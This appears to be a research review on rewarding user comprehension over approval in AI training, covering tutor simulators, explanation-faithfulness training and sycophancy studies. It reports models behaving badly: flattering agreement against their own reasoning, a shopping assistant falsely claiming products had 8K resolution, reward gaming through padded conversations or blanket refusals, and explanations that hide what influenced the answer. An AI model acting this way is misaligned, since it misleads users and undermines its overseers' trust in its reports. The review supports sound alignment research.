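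This is a severe test, because a pupil can go wrong in many ways, and another real pupil of the same ability would often have made a different mistake. But mistakes matter a great deal to a comprehension reward. Daniel, for example, thought he could stop using his brown inhaler when he felt better. If no simulated reader ever makes that mistake, a sentence that prevents it adds nothing to the reward, so training does not encourage the model to keep it.

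Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, got better results on a different test of realism. Their simulator keeps an explicit record of which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered and of five traits, such as perseverance and attention. It plans what the student will do before writing the reply. Human experts read replies to 1,000 real tutoring conversations and judged whether a pupil or a simulator had written each reply. They were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts were right only slightly more often with two earlier simulators (63.3% and 65.3%).

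The two papers measure different things, although both used conversations from the same tutoring platform. A simulated reply can pass for a pupil's and still contain a mistake that this particular pupil would not make. Such a reply is good enough for a role-play but not for a reward, which depends on the simulated pupil making mistakes where the real one would.

*PEARL* trained its tutor with simulated students, but the reward came from another model, which scored the conversations against a list of good teaching practices. No student took a test, so the reward did not measure tested understanding. The tutor's leakage score rose from 41.1 to 76.5, which means it gave away fewer answers. In blind comparisons of whole conversations, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model about two times in three, but they usually preferred GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash to the trained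 tutor.

Before the final adjustments, reinforcement learning had lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds while raising the judge's scores. A penalty for extra rounds brought the average back to 6.9 and slightly raised the overall score, so most of the extra conversation had been unnecessary. When Chang and colleagues tried the trained tutor with the two other simulators, it still scored 11 to 15 points higher than the original. Its improvement therefore did not depend only on the quirks of one simulated student, though it may depend on quirks that all three share.

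### Rewarding explanations that predict the model

A computer can grade a prediction test by comparing each answer with what the model does. This makes simulatability, the ability to predict a model's behavior, the easiest kind of understanding to reward.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. They trained the first model to imitate reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the reasoning misled the second model, the first model rewrote it to mention the cue's influence.

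Before training, the reader detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer on one set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Simply telling a model how it would be tested helped much less.

The gains shrank as the questions became more ordinary. When a language model wrote the new questions freely, predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the model's reasoning contributed nothing to that improvement, which came from its answers becoming easier to guess. The gains from training on planted cues also didn't carry over to the freely written questions, and they were small for cues that argued against an answer.

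The reward made the model more open about its reasons but did not improve those reasons. In one case, a woman asked whether eating her husband's doughnut was wrong and said she thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and told her it wasn't.

Explanations can also earn this kind of reward by being vague. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model to describe how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. A panel of judges, all played by a language model, then scored whether the first model's replies fitted the description. In early attempts, the model often settled on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any reply and doesn't help a user predict what the model will refuse. The researchers then required each description to state what the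 model would refuse, what it would do, and under what conditions. They also gave the judges conflicting ethical outlooks, so that the judges would disagree about whether a reply fitted a vague rule.

These changes made the descriptions much more useful. Another model, Gemini, used them to write requests that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 36% of those requests before training and 92% afterwards. It still complied with 99% of the requests that, according to the descriptions, it would accept.

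Pres and colleagues also kept the description fixed and trained the behaviour to match it. This cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 15.0% to 0.5%, but the descriptions then made another model's predictions worse. A developer who wants better explanations therefore has to keep the behaviour steady during training. Otherwise the model can score well by adopting simpler behaviour that is easier to explain, such as refusing every request.

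A model may also be able to identify what influenced its answer but leave it out of its explanation. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether each insertion changed the model's answer. For example, saying that Jordan "secretly" stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's answer about Jordan's motive from kindness to taking the credit. Models trained on labelled examples became good at identifying whether an insertion had changed their answers, but seldom mentioned the insertion in their explanations. Rewarding models for mentioning an insertion if and only if it had changed the answer raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66, where 1 would be perfect.

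### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

The results may depend on who reads the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues, whose prompt-editing experiments were described earlier, also trained models to explain their own behaviour. Five other models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then used the explanations to predict whether edits to a prompt would change the explained model's behaviour. Explanations from before the training did not improve any of the five models' predictions. Those from after the training helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

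The explanations had become confident and specific, and they were often wrong. Believing them could do little harm to a weak predictor's accuracy, but a strong predictor could already judge well from the conversation and did worse when it relied on them. The smaller of the two trained models had learned to write explanations that sounded good but did not reliably identify what had influenced its verdicts. It cited the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of cases where the opinion had made no difference.

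The models learned by imitating written explanations, and no reader's score affected their training, so this did not test a comprehension reward. It does show how such a reward could go wrong, because a developer who scored explanations with a weak simulated reader would have seen an improvement and carried on. It would be safer to score them with several readers of different ability and reject explanations that make any of those readers do worse. Nobody yet knows where human readers would fall in that range, and a pharmacist and her customer would probably differ.

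### Do the gains reach people?

None of these experiments tested what people understood after reading the trained model's explanations. In two of them, chess players and teachers judged the tutors, and in the rest, models read the explanations. Expert judgement is useful, particularly about factual errors, but it is still a form of approval, and students in earlier experiments often misjudged which explanations had helped them.

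Both tutor studies leave the question open. Yang, Wang and colleagues say that finding out whether real students improve would require a study of the tutor in live use. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers only short conversations and does not model longer-term learning, so it cannot show whether students would remember an explanation weeks later.

A developer could check a simulated reader against people before relying on it. A reasonable start would be fifty explanations of varying quality, each tested with a group of people who read it and a similar group who did not. If the simulator's results rank the explanations by uplift in much the same order as the people's results, the simulator is good enough to start training with. The developer should then repeat the check with explanations from the partly trained model, because training pushes the model toward whatever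 the simulator overrates, and agreement on the first fifty explanations is weak evidence of agreement on later ones.

The final comparison would need two assistants trained from the same starting model for the same number of steps, one on the comprehension reward and the other on approval. Each person would read explanations from one assistant, then answer questions that neither assistant nor any simulated reader had seen.

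## Whether rewarding understanding resists sycophancy better than rewarding approval

Rewarding approval encourages flattery whenever raters like hearing that they are right. If the reward is based on comprehension, complimenting a woman who takes warfarin doesn't raise the assistant's score, because it doesn't make her any better at choosing a painkiller. Agreeing with her when she is mistaken should lower the score.

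*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) provides some evidence that agreement lowers test scores. In the study, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed another sequence that fitted the rule. When the sequences came from a prepared list of random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule. When the chatbot chose them without special instructions, 5.9% did, about as few as when it was instructed to confirm each guess (8.4%). Someone who thinks the numbers must rise by two, and then sees 8-10-12, becomes more confident without learning anything new.

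A chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent did no worse than the ordinary chatbot (11.8%), so the choice of examples probably did more harm than the praise. Rewarding the chatbot for how many people found the rule would discourage those examples, but this is a prediction, because Batista and Griffiths did not train a model.

Removing the reward for agreement may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on a user's topic as in its advertised test results. If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, because a more reliable assistant would give bolder answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, its best policy is to move some answers towards what users already believe, even though it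 gains nothing from agreement itself. This result does not apply directly to a comprehension reward, which is given for accuracy. But a developer who verified only the surprising answers would bring back a similar incentive, because comfortable falsehoods would go unchecked.

### Three replies to a false belief

Suppose the woman asks again whether ibuprofen is fine as long as she takes it with food. The assistant could reply in three ways:

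- agree: "Yes, food protects your stomach, so you'll be fine."
- correct her clearly: "No. Food may protect your stomach, but ibuprofen and other anti-inflammatory painkillers still make bleeding more likely while you're on warfarin."
- correct her obscurely: "Concomitant NSAID use potentiates haemorrhagic risk in anticoagulated patients irrespective of prandial state."

People who share her belief rate each reply, restate it, and answer questions about which painkillers are safe. These scores are invented:

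| Reply | Approval | Accurate restatement of the reply | Answers marked against the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | **0.8** | **0.95** | 0.05 |
| Correct clearly | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.8** |
| Correct obscurely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An assistant that agrees with users earns high approval ratings and also scores well when users are asked to restate what it said, because a short sentence confirming what they already think is easy to repeat. Replacing the thumbs-up button with a teach-back would therefore train the assistant to teach falsehoods clearly. Agreeing with users' mistakes scores poorly only when their answers are graded against the facts rather than the assistant's explanation.

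An answer key could penalize agreement without any readers. A pharmacist who marked the replies for accuracy would give the reply that agrees 0 and both corrections 1. Testing readers also separates the clear correction from the obscure one, which matters because a woman who cannot follow the obscure one may go on taking ibuprofen.

Approval will not always favour agreement as it does here. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. For false claims about moral or personal matters,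 the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters preferred the less agreeable replies by 2.3 points. An approval reward from such raters might favour the clear correction too.

Developers would probably keep some approval in the reward, since people won't learn from an assistant they don't want to use. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) recommends that tutors combine students' preferences with measures of learning, because the style a student prefers may not teach best. In the example, the clear correction scores higher than agreement once the test against the facts makes up more than about 21% of the combined score. If raters preferred agreement more strongly, the test would need more weight.

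### How a model could earn the reward without informing people

An assistant may learn to teach only what the test covers. If every question about warfarin concerns painkillers, the reward gives the assistant no reason to mention antibiotics or alcohol. The developer should therefore draw the questions from everything the user needs to know to make the decision, and keep some topics out of training.

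Unwelcome facts are especially easy to omit this way. Someone asking about a treatment may want to hear how often it works and not how often it causes lasting harm. If no question covers the harm, an explanation that leaves it out gets full marks and probably better ratings too. The people writing the questions should therefore list the important facts before they see any explanation, and always include a question about the worst likely outcome.

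Simplification can also go too far. "Never take painkillers with warfarin" helps readers answer questions about ibuprofen and naproxen correctly, but leaves them in pain when they could have taken paracetamol. The test needs cases where the simple rule gives the wrong answer, and cases where the right answer is that the evidence is unclear. Otherwise the assistant could earn reward by sounding certain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward can redirect training pressure towards another. It cites a finding that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when its stated confidence is higher.

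Simulated readers also make sycophancy in particular harder to penalize. A capable model playing the woman may use facts about warfarin from its training to answer the safety questions correctly, even after the assistant has agreed with her mistake, so the assistant loses no reward for agreeing. The simulated reader has to answer according to her false belief and be able to keep doing so unless the assistant corrects it.

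The simulated reader must also resist the assistant about as much as people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulators. A reader this cooperative might accept the obscure correction and then answer as if it had understood.

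Agents can learn to exploit such differences during training. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent kept earning high rewards with the simulated user it trained on, while its performance with a different simulator rose and then fell. An agent trained with a more varied simulator earned lower rewards, but its performance with the different simulator held up better.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether training an assistant with a simulated user makes it better for real people. They trained copies of a small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the copy trained with a role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a model built from real users' messages won 58.1%. Using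 a larger role-playing model did not help.

Models judged the conversations in that experiment to produce the reward, and people then chose the assistant they preferred, so both the reward and the final comparison measured approval. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to train simulated readers on real people's answers.

### When there is no answer key

Many questions that invite flattery have no correct answer. Suppose a man shares the first chapter of his novel and asks whether he should quit his job to finish it. Nobody can write an answer key for whether he should quit or whether the chapter is good.

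Parts of his question do have answers, such as how many months his savings would last and whether he could return to his job, and the assistant can earn a comprehension reward on those. For some kinds of work, researchers could also plant a flaw, such as an arithmetic error in a business plan, and test whether the writer can find it after reading the feedback. Similarly, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built has separate labels for claims based on values and for personal experiences that nobody else can verify, so it does not have to mark them true or false.

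For the rest, developers need a different signal. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for encouraging honest answers where nobody can check them. The model answers the same question several times and predicts what its other replies will be. An answer earns a higher reward when it is more common than predicted. The paper proves that a reply that just follows the user earns less than an honest one if the other replies are honest. It also reports that sycophancy rises temporarily during training, while the predictions are still catching up. Because an honest opinion can still be mistaken, this method does not replace a test of understanding.

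Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, would reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. They propose an optional mode in which the user chooses whether the assistant should carry out requests, think things through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it. This respects the man's right to decide about his novel. But they acknowledge that such outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to attribute to a particular reply, and they have not trained a model this way.

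### Training on consequences

The closest direct comparison also used outcomes, although they were simulated and available immediately. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave either right after the conversation or after learning how the purchase turned out. The second method, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, does not test comprehension.

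In the main setting, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant could see the facts about three products, but the customer had to ask. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the assistants, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Each customer's true utility was

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer bought nothing}\\-1 & \text{if the product lacked the required feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

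A customer who paid $1,600 for an 8K television when another cost $1,000 would score 0.625.

Training an assistant on customers' immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility. With one common training algorithm, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. In one conversation, an assistant trained this way said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When customers rated after seeing the outcome, satisfaction and utility both rose during training, ending at 0.41 and 0.18, so a developer comparing only the final ratings would have chosen the assistant with the lower utility.

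Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each used one version to shop in one of ten scenarios.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After the simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

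People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. Regret here meant choosing to return the product.

The simulated outcomes depended on the product facts, which worked much like an answer key. Even when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, training produced a positive utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues attribute this result to the fact that the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant couldn't improve it by making false promises. A comprehension reward also needs to check users' understanding against something that doesn't depend on what the assistant told them.

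However, a customer could score 1 by following the advice to "buy the second one" without understanding why. The experiment therefore supports checking advice against facts, but it cannot show whether also testing understanding would help.

Liang and colleagues also tested the models for general sycophancy by measuring how much their answers shifted when a user's stated preferences changed. Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on simulated outcomes. The differences are in the expected direction but small, and the table gives no margins of error. Still, the score on this general test moved even though the training used shopping conversations.

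### Rewarding resistance to pressure

A developer could also leave out the reader and reward the assistant for standing firm. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, wrote two sets of evidence for each question, supporting opposite answers, and recorded what a model said after reading each. They then added a user who claimed authority and insisted on one of the answers. Their reward combines five scores:

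$$R = w_1 R_p + w_2 R_c + w_3 R_{pos} + w_4 R_q - w_5 R_g$$

$R_p$ is high when the reply does not contradict the model's reply without pressure. $R_c$ is high when the reply supports the answer the model gave from the same evidence. $R_{pos}$ gives extra credit for following the evidence when it goes against the user. $R_g$ penalises hedging and agreement with the user's opinion. $R_q$, used only for mathematics and physics, represents factual correctness. Each $w$ is the weight of one score.

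The trained models gave way less often on a test outside their training, in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Across five models, the rate fell from 69–80% to 53–64%. Removing one score from the reward mostly damaged the behaviour that score targeted. For example, without $R_p$, a measure of how far pressure shifted Llama 3.1's answers rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while the other measures changed little. Llama 3.1's results need particular caution because one table gives it identical results for facts and opinions on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

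Despite its name, $R_q$ compares the reply with the model's own answer from before the pressure, not with an outside answer key. It uses the same formula as $R_c$. A model that was wrong at the start could therefore be rewarded for staying wrong. Comparing against the earlier answer allows the method to be used for opinions, which have no answer key, but the training did not reduce two kinds of sycophancy common in personal advice: accepting a user's flawed premise and taking the user's side in moral disputes.

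This reward doesn't measure what a reader learns, so an assistant could resist pressure from every authority and still write explanations that nobody understands. The method may complement a comprehension reward, because an insistent user can make a model abandon an explanation that had been working.

### An experiment that would answer the question

No published experiment appears to have trained matched models, one rewarded for approval and the other for comprehension, and compared their sycophancy. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write tutoring messages that followed principles of good teaching and made a correct reply from the student more likely, according to a model that predicts students' answers. The evaluation covered those two goals but did not measure whether the tutor became less willing to agree with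 students' mistakes.

A comprehension reward differs from an approval reward in that it tests readers and uses the facts, so a direct experiment needs four versions of one assistant to separate the two effects.

| | No check against the facts | Check against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **No test of the reader** | *Approval*: the reader's rating | *Correctness*: a mark for whether the reply is true |
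| **Test of the reader** | *Restatement*: how accurately the reader repeats the reply | *Comprehension*: the reader's answers to held-out questions |

The same simulated readers can supply the ratings, restatements and answers for all four. The reward should be the only difference, unlike in the chess study by Yang, Wang and colleagues, where one tutor's reward had extra components. A good template is the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B under marking schemes that either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

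The user should state a false belief in a third of the training questions, a true belief in another third, and no belief in the rest. If every stated belief were false, an assistant could do well by contradicting everybody. The starting model should also take every test, since Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training. If the starting model is already very sycophantic, all four rewards might reduce agreement, or none might reduce it much.

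The main measure would be how often each version endorses a false belief on subjects that were not part of its training. Two existing tests would suit this:

- SycoDrift, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, has 3,298 messages from invented users, with notes on whether each claim deserves agreement. Researchers can also put a profile of the user before the message, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.
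- EduFrameTrap, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) present in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, has students defend a misconception by citing their notes, pleading not to be told they are wrong, or using advanced jargon out of context. Its test set contains 2,268 short conversations.

The researchers should score deference to an initial claim separately from giving way after an objection, as Yao and colleagues do. Some objections should name a wrong alternative, because most of the assistants in that study abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones when objections did this. People should mark a sample of replies without knowing which version wrote them, because politely giving in can look like good teaching, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out, and the SycoDrift grader disagreed with human judgements on about 8% of examples.

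Reliably detecting a drop in agreement from 30% to 27% would take about 3,550 unrelated questions per version. SycoDrift has nearly that many, and giving every version the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive. Each version also needs several training runs, since two runs with the same reward could differ by three points.

People then have to use the assistants. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) offers a suitable measure. In that study, 24 students rated twelve statements about a programming task from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after working with either a more sycophantic or a less sycophantic chatbot. If the scale is reversed for false statements, every positive score indicates a correct belief. The average then falls when a chatbot makes someone more confident in a mistaken belief, which a count of right answers would not show. The new experiment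 should recruit people who hold the false beliefs and ask for their ratings before and after they learn the truth.

The researchers should write down in advance how they will interpret the results:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Comprehension endorses fewer false beliefs than approval, without rejecting more true ones, and people learn more from it. | Rewarding tested understanding resists sycophancy better. |
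| Correctness endorses as few false beliefs as comprehension. | The answer key provides the resistance. Only better learning could justify the cost of testing readers. |
| Restatement endorses fewer false beliefs than approval. | Testing readers helps even without the facts, contrary to the three-reply example. |
| Comprehension improves simulated readers' scores but not people's. | The assistant has learned to exploit the simulator. |
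| Comprehension endorses fewer factual errors but flatters people more about their own work or choices. | The sycophancy has moved to questions without an answer key. |
| Comprehension and approval endorse false beliefs about equally often, and the study was large enough to detect a three-point difference. | Changing the reward at this stage does not help much. |
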